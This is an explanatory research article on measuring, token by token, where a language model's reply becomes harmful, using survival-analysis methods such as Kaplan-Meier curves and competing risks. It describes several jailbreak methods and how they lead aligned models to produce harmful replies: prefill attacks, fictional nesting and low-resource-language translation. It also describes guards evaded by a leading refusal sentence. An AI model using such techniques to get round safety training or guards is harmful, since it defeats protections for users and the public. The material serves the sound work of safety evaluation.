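# Measuring how refusal declines across token positions in a language model's reply

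## Refusal, token positions and what one safety score leaves out

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Companies that offer such models as chat assistants train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and researchers usually measure the result with one number, the share of harmful requests that still get a harmful reply. But a model writes its reply piece by piece, so a failure can begin at any point, and this number doesn't show where. One reply may give harmful instructions from its first word, while another opens with a refusal and gives the same instructions three paragraphs later. Measuring refusal by position means estimating, at each point in the reply, how likely the model is to stop behaving safely.

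### How a model writes a reply

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a token as a word or part of a word, and punctuation marks take up tokens too. In English, 100 tokens make about 75 words, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, so a 500-word page runs to roughly 670 tokens. The ratio varies with the language and the model. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. Token 50 can therefore fall at different points in a reply, depending on the language and the model. Reasoning models also produce hidden tokens before the visible answer, so anyone counting positions has to state which token is number 1.

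Write $x$ for the request and $y_{<t}$ for the reply tokens before position $t$. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary:

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The software around the model draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the software draws a special end-of-response token or the reply hits a length limit. Models that work this way are called autoregressive. Each token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so an unusual draw at position 1 can shift every distribution after it. Because the draws are random, the same request can produce a refusal on one run and a full answer on the next.

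Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across billions of words of text, mostly from the web. A base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user asks. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced a similar request about the theory of gravity. Two further stages of training mostly fix this. In instruction tuning, the model learns from sample requests paired with good responses, some of which are refusals. In preference alignment, it learns to favour whichever of two responses raters preferred. A base model that has gone through these stages is called an aligned model. Much of the research on refusal uses Meta's Llama-2-7B as the base model and Llama-2-7B-Chat as its aligned counterpart.

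A refusal is a reply, or a part of one, that declines the request. Refusals tend to be formulaic. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave models the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI test set. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and an aligned version of Google's Gemma-7B began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

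A refusal can also come later in a reply, though, and it may not be written by the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs separate safety classifiers alongside several of them. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, these can decline a request before any output or cut a reply off partway through. A reply can also be safe without being a refusal, since a model can go along with a harmful request and produce something useless. For this reason, *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) reports both a refusal rate and a rate of unsafe replies.

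A prefill is text that someone other than the model places at the start of the model's reply, and the model must continue from it. It began as a convenience for developers. For example, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommends starting the reply with an opening curly bracket so that the model skips its preamble and outputs structured data directly. An attacker can use the same feature to start the reply with "Sure, here's a detailed guide". *J-Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defence against such attacks, counts positions from the start of the chat, so if the reply begins at position $p$ and the attacker fixes $k$ tokens, the model's first free token is at position $p + k$. If positions are instead counted from 1 at the start of the reply, that token is at position $k + 1$.

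According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, models from Claude 4.6 onward return an error when a request contains a prefilled reply. Anyone who runs a model with public weights on their own machine can still prefill its replies. Prefilling is useful for measurement as well as for attacks, because aligned models seldom begin a harmful answer by themselves. A researcher can supply the opening and observe what the model does next.

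### What attack success rate discards

The standard safety score is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of harmful requests, usually under some attack, that end in a reply judged harmful. For $n$ requests $x_i$ with replies $y_i$,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i, y_i)$$

where the judge $J$ returns 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases to search for, or another language model. (When there is no attack, Qi and colleagues use the name "harmfulness rate" for the same fraction.)

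The choice of judge can greatly change the score. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The attack had a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 96.0% when every reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model graded the content of the replies. On one of the three target models, 31 of the 50 selected replies only translated the request back into English.

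The score also depends on the number of attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and one success in $K$ attempts is enough, the expected score is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p = 0.01$, the expected score rises from 1% for one attempt to about 60% for 90, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

Even with a flawless judge and a fixed number of attempts, ASR would not show where in a reply the failure occurs. Suppose two models each answer 100 harmful requests, with replies of up to 1,000 tokens, and both produce 40 harmful replies, for an ASR of 40%. Model A's harmful replies turn harmful within the first five tokens, while Model B's do so around token 700. If the length limit were cut to 500 tokens, A would still score 40%, but B would score zero. A filter that checks only the first 50 tokens could catch any of A's failures but none of B's.

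The onset, $T$, is the position of the first harmful token in a reply. If the judge marks every reply that contains harmful content, the ASR at a length limit $L$ estimates the probability that $T \le L$, which is one point on a curve over all values of $L$. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) draws a parallel with clinical trials that applies here. Nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Comparing ASRs from tests with different length limits has the same defect whenever some harm starts late.

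There is some evidence that real models with similar scores fail in different ways. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested four models with DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction, using 60 harmful prompts each. It succeeded 55.0% of the time on a Llama model and 58.3% on a Qwen model. They also measured how strongly each model's next-token scores favoured words of compliance over words of refusal, both before the reply and at every step of it. The two models differed by 0.57 on a scale where 1 is the gap between typical harmful and typical harmless prompts, with a wide 95% interval of 0.24 to 1.03. This supports the claim that models with equal attack success rates can fail through different processes. It does not establish that harmful text begins at different points in their replies, because the study measured next-token scores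 rather than where that text begins.

### Four curves that share a name

One further tool is necessary before the curves themselves. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution $P$ lies from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "I", which opens a refusal, and "Sure". After a harmful request the aligned model gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives 0.2 and 0.8. Then

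$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8} \approx 1.354 - 0.208 = 1.146$$

If at some later position the aligned model gives 0.5 and 0.5 while the base model gives 0.45 and 0.55, the divergence is only about 0.005. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The value also depends on which model is $P$, and with the base model as $P$, the first example comes to 1.363. Because the divergence is never negative, it doesn't show which token became more likely. Training that made "Sure" more likely would raise it just as training that made "I" more likely does.

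People speak loosely of refusal "decaying" over a reply, and they may have any of four curves in mind.

The *divergence profile* plots the KL divergence between the aligned and base models' next-token predictions at each position. To obtain it, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo (one that no longer refused) write a harmful answer to each HEx-PHI instruction. They then fed these answers to both models, so the profile shows where training changed the predictions on text that neither model wrote. In the models they tested, the change was mostly in the first few tokens, a condition they named shallow alignment.

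The *recovery curve*, $r(k)$, is the probability that the model refuses after the first $k$ tokens of its reply have been fixed to harmful text. To measure it, experimenters prefill $k$ tokens, let the model write the rest, count the refusals, and repeat this with longer prefills. Qi and colleagues ran this experiment but counted harmful continuations instead of refusals. If no continuation counts as both, one minus their harmful fraction is an upper bound on $r(k)$. It is not an exact value because some continuations are neither harmful nor a refusal.

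The *hazard of onset*, $h(t)$, is measured on replies that the model writes entirely by itself. A researcher samples many complete replies, finds the first harmful token in each reply that has one, and divides the number of replies whose first harmful token is at position $t$ by the number that reached $t$ with no harmful content. If 200 replies reach token 30 with no harmful content and 4 of them turn harmful at that token, the hazard there is 0.02.

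A researcher can estimate the *hazard that a refusal begins* with the same kind of sampling by treating the first token of a refusal as the event. If the count starts after a prefill, the probabilities that a refusal begins at each later position add up to $r(k)$. Park and colleagues record a proxy for this event, the first step at which the model scores refusal words higher than compliance words. If that doesn't happen before the reply ends, they treat the reply as right-censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event. The proxy can occur without a refusal. In one successful attack on a Mistral model, the scores crossed over at step 42, but the judge still counted the reply as harmful.

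These curves can move separately, so the hazard of onset can stay flat in ordinary use while recovery falls steeply. Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves all later tokens as they were in the base model, which would complete the answer with certainty. The divergence profile is then positive at position 1 and zero from there on. The model never begins this answer, so it adds nothing to the hazard of onset at any position, but $r(k)$ is zero as soon as someone supplies the first token. Measurements of Llama-2-7B-Chat show a similar pattern. It gave no harmful replies to HEx-PHI when it wrote its replies unaided, but gave harmful ones 57.0% of the time after 40 forced tokens.

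The divergence profile can also drop without any loss of safety. When Qi and colleagues forced the *base* Llama-2-7B to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A base model already continues a refusal as a refusal because its training text contains plenty of them, so alignment training may have little left to change once a refusal is under way. A small divergence at token 20 is therefore no sign of danger in a refusal, but it is more worrying in a harmful answer, which the base model tends to continue.

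The hazard that a refusal begins is easy to misread for a different reason. If 96 of 100 replies open with a refusal, this hazard is 0.96 at the first token, and only four replies remain in which a refusal could still begin. The curve will probably drop sharply at token 2. The drop happens because the model refuses so early, and it doesn't show whether the other four replies are harmful.

This raises two questions, which need different curves to answer. The first is whether time-to-event methods, which statisticians developed for data such as patients' survival times, suit the two hazards. Many replies, like many patients' records, end before the event occurs. But unlike a patient who moves away and may still die unobserved, a reply that ends in a refusal can no longer produce a harmful token. The second question is how much of a model's safe behaviour depends on its first few tokens. Most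 of the evidence on that comes from divergence profiles and recovery curves, both of which rely on harmful text that the model did not generate itself.

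## Finding the token at which a reply becomes unsafe

To estimate the hazard of onset, a researcher first has to identify the token at which each harmful reply becomes unsafe. This is harder than dating a death in a medical study, because a reply may open with a warning, move on to general background and only gradually become specific enough to be dangerous. Two careful readers can disagree about where it became unsafe.

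Most of the data on onset come from work on streaming guards, classifiers that score a reply as the model writes it and can cut it off. Their developers want the guard to fire where harm starts, so they have tried several ways to locate that point.

### Ways to date the onset

Early work looked for refusals rather than harm. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a fixed list, anywhere in the text. Each match has an exact position, but the phrase there may not be a refusal. A list that includes "I cannot" also matches "I cannot stress enough how much timing matters", and the method misses refusals that use none of the listed phrases. It also doesn't show where harm begins, so a reply that refuses in its first sentence and then gives harmful instructions is counted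 only as a refusal.

To find where a reply becomes unsafe, a researcher can show a judge model the first token, then the first two, and so on, and record the shortest prefix that the judge marks as unsafe. However, many judges are trained on complete replies and wrongly flag partial ones. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on complete replies, using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as its base. It wrongly flagged about 7% of benign replies when it read them whole and about 37% when it read growing prefixes, even though a reply counted as harmful only after ten unsafe verdicts.

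Even if the judge handles fragments well, false alarms build up over repeated checks. With a 1% false alarm rate per check, 20 independent checks would wrongly flag about 18% of safe replies. Errors on the same reply are probably correlated, so the real figure should be lower. In a harmful reply, any false alarm before the true onset makes the recorded onset too early.

It takes less compute to show a strong model the finished reply once and ask where the harm starts. For *Kelp*, a streaming guard since renamed *PlugGuard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model Kimi-K2 for the first harmful word and recorded its index. For *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) had a judge model copy out the first passage that made the reply unsafe, then searched the reply for that passage and stored the position of its first character. That position doesn't depend on how a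 model splits text into tokens, and a passage is easier to locate than a single word, which may occur earlier in a harmless sense.

With both methods, however, a judge that has read explicit instructions at the end of a reply may see harm in an innocent opening. Kimi-K2 matched human labels 97% of the time in tests by Li, Wu and colleagues, but those labels covered whole replies rather than positions within them.

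Human marking is the natural check on these methods, but the Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes low agreement between annotators on individual tokens. The team therefore asked people to mark the earliest unsafe sentence instead and dropped replies with inconsistent annotations, which left 813 ordinary replies. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark individual tokens in 300 replies, but chose replies in which the unsafe passages were easy to locate. Lenin and colleagues assigned no onset when two judges disagreed, and left those replies out of training. All three datasets therefore probably contain too few replies that turn harmful gradually, where the choice of method matters most.

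Word-class rules avoid asking anyone about individual tokens. Li, Sheng and colleagues needed token labels for FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 replies. Their paper mentions four labelling strategies but reports results for three:

- They ran each harmful reply through an aligned model and an uncensored version of it, and marked the tokens whose probabilities differed by a wide margin (0.5).
- They had GPT-4o-mini make the reply harmless by deleting words only, and marked the deleted words.
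- They had a language model label each sentence as harmful or benign, and marked the content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, in the harmful sentences.

They trained a small guard model on each set of labels. The models' macro F1 scores, which average performance on harmful and benign replies, were 89.9, 92.8 and 97.9 respectively, so the team kept the word-class rule. But these scores measure how well the models classified whole replies, so they don't show which method best locates where a reply becomes unsafe.

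For research on refusal by position, the probability method would also be close to circular. Qi and colleagues found that alignment had changed predictions mostly in the first few tokens, so a method that looks for changed predictions would tend to find "harm" there. The word-class rule relies on the sentence labels and places the onset at the first content word of the first harmful sentence. Sentences in FineHarm's harmful replies average about 20 words, so the true onset could be well over ten words later. The sentence labels were also strict. The team kept only replies whose sentence labels agreed with the whole-reply label, which left 16,245 of 29,564 benign replies.

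### Checking a reply at intervals

Running a judge after every token takes a lot of compute, so researchers often check less frequently. In a speed test, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reran a guard on the whole reply so far after every 32 new tokens. Li, Wu and colleagues ran Meta's LlamaGuard 3 on chunks of 10 tokens.

Suppose a judge reads a reply every 50 tokens, passes it at token 100 and flags it at token 150. If both verdicts are right, the onset lies somewhere from 101 to 150. Statisticians call this interval censoring: the event happened between two observations, at an unknown point. The data then support a statement about the window only, and the reply should enter the analysis through

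$$\Pr(100 < T \le 150)$$

Recording the onset as token 150 places it up to 49 tokens too late, or 24.5 on average if every position in the window is equally likely. It also creates artificial spikes in the hazard at tokens 50, 100 and 150, with zeros between them. The loss of precision is worst at the start of the reply, where the first window covers tokens 1 to 50, so the data cannot test a claim about the first five tokens. A sensible schedule would check each of the first 20 or so tokens and then space the checks more widely.

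If the judge never reverses an unsafe verdict as the reply grows, a researcher can find the token by binary search. The researcher runs the judge on a harmful reply up to its midpoint, keeps whichever half contains the change in verdict, and repeats the process within that half. Ten checks are enough to find the exact token in a reply of 1,024 tokens. If a later disclaimer can change the verdict back to safe, the verdict may switch several times, and the search will find only one of the switches.

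Interval censoring also lets the analyst keep replies when annotators disagree about where the harm begins. If one annotator marks token 40 and another marks token 90, the analyst can record an onset between 40 and 90. This doesn't help when they disagree about whether the reply is harmful at all.

### Two datasets that disagree about early onset

In Li, Wu and colleagues' data, only 1.25% of replies had their first harmful word among the first ten words (roughly 13 tokens in English). The other ranges, counting words from 0, were 10–49, 50–99, 100–999, and 1,000 or more, and most first harmful words fell in the later ranges. The paper doesn't state how many replies it counted.

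Lenin and colleagues report nearly the opposite pattern in the corpus for the first phase of their training, where 141,599 of 144,721 unsafe replies (97.8%) were harmful from the first token. If we keep only the harmful replies, a hazard curve from this corpus would be almost entirely a spike at token 1, where a curve from Kelp's data would be close to zero.

Part of the gap comes from the models that wrote the replies. Li, Wu and colleagues collected replies from ordinary instruction-tuned models such as Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Lenin and colleagues also used models with reduced safety training, which tend to start answering immediately. The two groups also used different rules for locating where harm begins. In a reply that begins "Sure, here is how to get past the lock", a judge that copies out the unsafe passage may start at "Sure", while one that identifies the first harmful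 word will pick a later word. This difference would usually move the onset by a sentence or less, so I suspect the choice of models accounts for more of the gap. Applying both rules to the same replies would show how much the rules contribute.

Neither figure is a good estimate for chat assistants in general. Li, Wu and colleagues generated one reply per request with random sampling turned off, so their data cannot show how onset varies between runs. They used the 1.25% figure to support training the guard to treat the first ten tokens of every reply as harmless, so the guard's low scores on those tokens are not evidence about onset. Lenin and colleagues built a second corpus in which 51.2% of unsafe replies start with safe text, but they wrote the safe and harmful parts separately to get that mix. The onsets are therefore known exactly, but the percentage cannot be used to estimate how often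 late onset occurs.

The distribution of harmful words in FineHarm doesn't give a third estimate, because it pools all the harmful words and doesn't show where the first one falls. Harmful words make up about a third of the text in harmful replies and are spread roughly evenly through them.

### Harm can be decided before it appears

All the onsets so far date the appearance of harm. A reply may have been very likely to turn harmful long before that. Let $v(t)$ be the probability that a reply ends up harmful, given the request and the first $t$ tokens. A researcher can estimate it by prefilling those tokens and counting the harmful continuations. Harm is decided at the first position where this probability reaches some high threshold, for example 85%:

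$$D = \min\{t : v(t) \ge 0.85\}$$

If any harmful content makes the whole reply harmful, then $v(T) = 1$, because no continuation can remove what the reply already contains. It follows that $D \le T$. Harm cannot be decided after it appears, but it can be decided much earlier. (Harm information, the share of the variance in final harmfulness that each token settles, measures the same idea without a threshold.)

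For example, suppose a reply begins "Sure, here is a complete guide", spends two paragraphs on history and gives its first dangerous instruction at token 160. If 90% of continuations from token 3 are harmful, and fewer than 85% are from any earlier point, then $D = 3$ and $T = 160$. A late onset is therefore compatible with an early decision, so Kelp's 1.25% neither contradicts nor supports the claim that a model's safety depends on its first few tokens. The decision can even precede the reply, giving $D = 0$, because a model with no safety training may be almost certain to comply before it has written anything.

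Finding $D$ requires sampling continuations as well as reading the text. One FineHarm request asks for sorted numbers, a poem, steps for breaking into someone's email, and a breakfast recipe. The reply starts with "Sure, I can help you with those tasks!", sorts the numbers and writes the poem. It then condemns the break-in but explains how to do it. The harm appears well into the reply. It may have been decided in the first line, but the model might also have declined the third task on another run, and we could only estimate how often by sampling.

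The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes training labels that use both ideas. For each token, several language models continued the reply from that point, and the token passed the first test if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or "controversial". The team chose this threshold because it matched human annotations well in a pilot. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, then judged the text up to that token without predicting what would follow. The onset was the first token to pass both tests. The team added the second test because models often continued harmless text in harmful ways, so the first test alone would have placed many onsets too early. The continuations came from a mixture of models, and the model that wrote the reply might have continued it differently.

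The same distinction complicates comparisons between guards. Fang and colleagues compared two trained guards, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and the monitor of Li, Sheng and colleagues, with their human-marked onsets, and found that both fired systematically early. They attribute this to overfitting, which makes the guards react to isolated keywords. That may be right, but Li, Sheng and colleagues trained their monitor to anticipate harm, and it stopped harmful replies after 18% of their tokens on average. A guard that correctly predicts harm will look premature if it is judged by when the harm appears.

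The Qwen team's guards look better in the team's own test, where the first flagged token fell inside the sentence that people had marked in about 86% of the 813 replies. But a flag can land anywhere in that sentence and still count, and the two tests used different replies. Fang and colleagues also report positions as fractions of reply length, which can't be used directly in a hazard curve over tokens because the 10% mark is token 5 in a 50-token reply and token 100 in a 1,000-token one.

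A guard can also fire early because its output doesn't depend on the reply. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 pairs of replies to the same request, in which one reply turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. On the harmful replies, their first-phase guard fired a median of 40 tokens before the onset. But it fired on both replies in 45.8% of pairs, on neither in 40.4%, on the harmful one alone in 13.9%, and never on the safe one alone. Lenin and colleagues conclude that the guard was classifying the request, which both replies shared. When a guard fires is therefore a poor substitute for a marked onset. The same caution applies to detectors that output a hazard directly and to refusal margins read from a model's next-token scores.

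### Replies that refuse and comply

Some replies contain both a refusal and harmful content, and a judge needs explicit rules for them. For one group of replies, Li, Wu and colleagues gave Kimi-K2 rules that can conflict. They told it to mark a reply as harmless if it refuses or warns about risks, and as harmful if it contains prohibited content. A reply that warns about the risks and then gives prohibited instructions meets both conditions.

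Lenin and colleagues judge whether a reply is unsafe by its content alone. If a reply declines and then gives a procedure, they count it as unsafe from where the procedure begins. In their first corpus, 7.0% of all replies partly refused and partly complied. An earlier version of their guard missed harmful replies when someone put a single sentence of refusal in front of them.

Even a content rule leaves room for choice when a reply moves gradually from a disclaimer into harm. Li, Wu and colleagues show a Qwen3-8B reply that opens with an ethical disclaimer, moves on to a "hypothetical experiment" and ends with concrete technical steps. Their guard's risk score is below 0.5 during the disclaimer, rises from 0.53 to 0.80 in the middle, and exceeds 0.9 at the end. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 would therefore place the onset in different parts of the reply. Similarly, a FineHarm reply about poaching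 first calls it illegal, then continues with "However" and announces a step-by-step guide. The onset could be the word "However", the announcement or the first step. I would choose the first step, because the earlier words only introduce it.

Late refusals need a rule as well. If a model agrees to help and then refuses before writing anything harmful, there is no onset. If it refuses after giving instructions, the onset stands, because the user has already seen them. A judge that reads the whole reply may forgive the earlier passage, and then $v(T)$ can be less than 1 and the guarantee that $D \le T$ no longer holds. One workable set of rules is:

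| Reply | Onset of harm | Start of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer, then instructions | First token of the instructions | None |
| Refusal, then instructions | First token of the instructions | First token of the refusal |
| Instructions, then refusal | First token of the instructions | First token of the refusal |
| Agreement, then refusal with no harm | None | First token of the refusal |

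As the second row shows, a refusal rules out a later onset only if the reply never goes back on it. An analyst who stops reading each reply at its first refusal phrase will miss the harm in every reply that refuses and then complies.

Researchers should fix these rules before they see any curves, since a small change in their wording can move many onsets. They can then repeat the analysis under a second reasonable set of rules. If a drop in the hazard after the first few tokens disappears under the second set, it came from the labelling.

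## Hazard, censoring and Kaplan-Meier curves over token positions

Once a researcher has a rule for identifying where harm begins, each sampled reply can be recorded as a token position and an outcome. The outcome is that the reply turned harmful, finished safely or reached the length limit at that position. Methods from medical statistics apply to these records with little change, but completed refusals are easy to mishandle.

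This example uses 100 invented replies to harmful requests, with a length limit of 300 tokens. A reply is at risk at a position if the model is still writing it and it contains nothing harmful so far. Harmful content can begin anywhere within a band of positions, but every refusal ends on the band's last token.

| Tokens (invented data) | Replies at risk | Onsets | Completed refusals | Stopped by the limit | Hazard over the band | Hazard per token |
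|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 2.2% |
| 11–50 | 80 | 16 | 24 | 0 | 20% | 0.56% |
| 51–150 | 40 | 4 | 26 | 0 | 10% | 0.11% |
| 151–300 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10% | 0.07% |

### Hazard and survival

Textbooks usually define hazard as a rate in continuous time. Tokens come in whole numbers, so the discrete version fits better, and there the hazard is an ordinary probability. Suppose for the moment that nothing except harm can end a reply. With $T$ as the position of onset, *Deep Learning for Survival Analysis* (2023), a review of the field, gives the hazard and the survival function in this form:

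$$h(t)=\Pr(T=t \mid T\ge t), \qquad S(t)=\Pr(T>t)=\prod_{j=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(j)\bigr)$$

The product follows from the definition of hazard. The probability that a reply gets past token 3 without harm is the probability that it gets past token 1, times the probability that it gets past token 2 given that it passed token 1, times the probability that it gets past token 3 given that it passed both. The probability that onset falls exactly at $t$ is $S(t-1)\,h(t)$, because the reply has to stay harmless through token $t-1$ and then turn harmful at token $t$.

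In the invented data, the hazard over a band is the number of onsets divided by the number of replies at risk when the band begins. The first two bands both come out at 20%, but the second is four times as long. To compare them, assume that the hazard is constant within a band. If a band of $w$ tokens has hazard $q$, the hazard per token is

$$h = 1-(1-q)^{1/w}$$

For the first band this gives $1-0.8^{1/10}$, or about 2.2%. Dividing 20% by 10 gives 2.0%, which is slightly too low because fewer replies remain at risk later in the band. The other bands give 0.56%, 0.11% and 0.07%, so the hazard per token falls about thirtyfold over the reply. This could happen even if no single reply gets safer as it goes on, because the most dangerous prompts may produce their harm early and drop out of the count.

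Small hazards accumulate over a long reply. A reply that continued for 2,000 tokens at the last band's hazard would have about a 75% chance of turning harmful.

### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

The standard way to estimate $S(t)$ from incomplete records comes from Kaplan and Meier, in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958). They called the event of interest a death and anything that stops observation first a loss, and they noted that a "death" could be any event at all. Their method divides the time axis into intervals, estimates the share of items that get through each interval, and multiplies the shares together. If $n_j$ replies are at risk at position $j$ and $d_j$ of them turn harmful there, the estimate is

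$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{j\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

A position with no onset contributes a factor of 1, so the curve is a step function that drops only where harm begins. The method needs no assumption about the curve's shape. A reply that leaves the risk set early still counts in $n_j$ for every position it reached.

For the invented data, with refusals treated as losses, the estimate at token 300 is

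$$\hat S(300)=0.8\times0.8\times0.9\times0.9=0.518$$

This puts the share of replies that turn harmful at 48.2%. The arithmetic is right, but the treatment of refusals is not.

An onset and a loss can fall on the same token, so we need a rule for ordering them. Kaplan and Meier place deaths just before losses, which means a reply that turns harmful at token 300 counts as an onset even if the limit stops it there.

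They also give a standard error, close to one that Greenwood had derived earlier for life tables, and it now usually carries his name:

$$\mathrm{SE}\bigl(\hat S(t)\bigr)=\hat S(t)\sqrt{\sum_{j\le t}\frac{d_j}{n_j\,(n_j-d_j)}}$$

The standard error is 0.040 after the first band, the same as for an ordinary percentage based on 100 replies. It then rises to 0.048, 0.053 and 0.072. The last band accounts for over half of the sum under the square root because it has one onset among only ten replies. The 48.2% estimate therefore has a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 62%. Kaplan and Meier suggest expressing the precision as an effective sample size, the number of complete observations that would give the same precision. Here it is about 48, less than half the number of replies.

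The formula treats replies as independent and onsets as known exactly. If the 100 replies came from ten prompts, or if the judge often misplaces the onset, the true uncertainty is larger.

### Replies that run into the length limit

Five of the invented replies reach token 300 without ending or producing harmful content, so the researcher knows only that $T>300$ for them. These replies are right-censored, which means they belong in the risk set at every position up to 300 and provide no information about later positions.

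Five of the invented replies had not turned harmful when they reached the 300-token limit, but it would be wrong to call them safe because they might have turned harmful later. Another 41 turned harmful within the limit, so with no limit the count could have ended anywhere from 41 to 46. Kaplan and Meier give the example of a test in which half the items die on the first day and the other half are still alive after 1,000 days. The result to report is 50% survival at 1,000 days, with no claim about indefinite survival.

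The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes independent censoring, which means that replies censored at a given position face the same later hazard as those that remain. Putter, Fiocco and Geskus (2007), in *Tutorial in biostatistics*, consider this assumption generally safe when observation stops because the study ends. A fixed length limit stops observation in the same way, since nothing in the reply affects where the limit falls.

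Censored replies are most useful when tests have different token limits. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on language models, found that the number of generated tokens could drastically change the attack success rate, and then fixed its limit at 512. But a researcher may already have a small batch of long replies and a large batch of short ones. Kaplan and Meier work through a similar case, in which 100 items are tested for two years and 1,000 more for one year. In the first batch, 30 items survive the first year and 15 survive the second. In the second batch, 250 survive their only year. One-year survival is 280 out of 1,100, or 0.255. Half of the 30 items followed into the second year survived it, so two-year survival is about 0.127. Discarding the 250 survivors of the second batch would give 15 out of 850, or 0.018, which Kaplan and Meier call absurd. The calculation is the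 same for replies, with blocks of 300 tokens in place of years.

Nagpal (2025), in *Estimation of Language Model Generation Length under a Context Window*, applied the method to reply length, so the event was the end of the reply and was unrelated to safety. He took real conversations of known length and simulated a limit of 512 tokens on each prompt and reply combined. The true share of replies up to 256 tokens long was 0.491. On one part of the data, the estimate was 0.601 when he dropped the cut-off replies, 0.527 when he treated them as complete, and 0.480 with Kaplan-Meier. The limit on a reply depends on the length of its prompt, so the censoring is independent only if prompt length and reply length are unrelated. A relationship between the two may explain part of the remaining error.

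A safety filter that cuts off a reply partway is a more serious problem. If the filter works, it removes replies that were about to turn harmful, so the remaining replies no longer represent them. Putter and colleagues describe the same bias in medical studies where the sickest patients tend to drop out, which makes survival look better than it is. Researchers should switch the filter off to study the model's behavior, or they can count a filter stop as a separate outcome if they want to study the whole product.

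### Why a completed refusal is different

Putter and colleagues' independence condition fails for refusals, because a reply that has finished refusing faces no later hazard. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) defines a competing event as one that makes the event of interest impossible. For example, a man who has died of heart disease cannot later die of prostate cancer, so his outcome in a study of prostate cancer deaths is known rather than missing. *Competing Risks* (2025), a paper on risk models and fairness, describes treating such events as censoring as "common but flawed".

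In the invented data, if the analyst censors the 24 refusals that finish at token 50, the calculation treats them as if they had continued through the two later bands, each with a 10% hazard. A reply that continues through both bands has a 19% chance of turning harmful, so this adds $24\times0.19=4.56$ onsets that never happened. Censoring the 26 refusals that finish at token 150 adds $26\times0.10=2.6$ more. Together with the 41 real onsets, this makes 48.16, the Kaplan-Meier figure.

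The correct calculation tracks how many replies are still open, meaning that they have neither turned harmful nor finished. Let $g(t)$ be the hazard of a completed refusal, defined like $h(t)$ but for the other event. The probability $U(t)$ that a reply is still open after token $t$, and the cumulative incidence $F(t)$ of harm, are

$$U(t)=\prod_{j=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(j)-g(j)\bigr), \qquad F(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{t}U(j-1)\,h(j)$$

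Each term of $F(t)$ is the probability that a reply is still open just before a position, multiplied by the hazard at that position. Estimating both hazards by simple proportions gives the Aalen-Johansen estimate of $F(t)$. This is a special case of the method that *An Empirical Transition Matrix for Non-homogeneous Markov Chains Based on Censored Observations* (Aalen and Johansen, 1978) developed for processes that move between several states. *PyDTS* (2022), a Python package for discrete-time data, uses the same formulas for its predictions.

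| Up to token | Harmful, $F(t)$ | Refused | Still open, $U(t)$ | Harmful by Kaplan-Meier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 0% | 80% | 20.0% |
| 50 | 36% | 24% | 40% | 36.0% |
| 150 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 42.4% |
| 300 | 41% | 54% | 5% | 48.2% |

The two estimates of harm agree up to token 50, because no refusal has finished before then, and differ afterwards. The first three columns add up to 100% in every row, but Kaplan-Meier estimates for the two events can add up to more than 100%. If the analyst instead treats refusal as the event and onsets as censored, the Kaplan-Meier estimate of refusal by token 300 is 90.4%. Adding the 48.2% estimate for harm gives 138.6%.

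The same thing happened when Putter and colleagues followed 329 men with HIV and asked which came first, AIDS or a more aggressive form of the virus. After 13 years the Kaplan-Meier estimates were 0.567 for AIDS and 0.496 for the more aggressive virus, which add up to more than 1. The cumulative incidences were 0.408 and 0.375.

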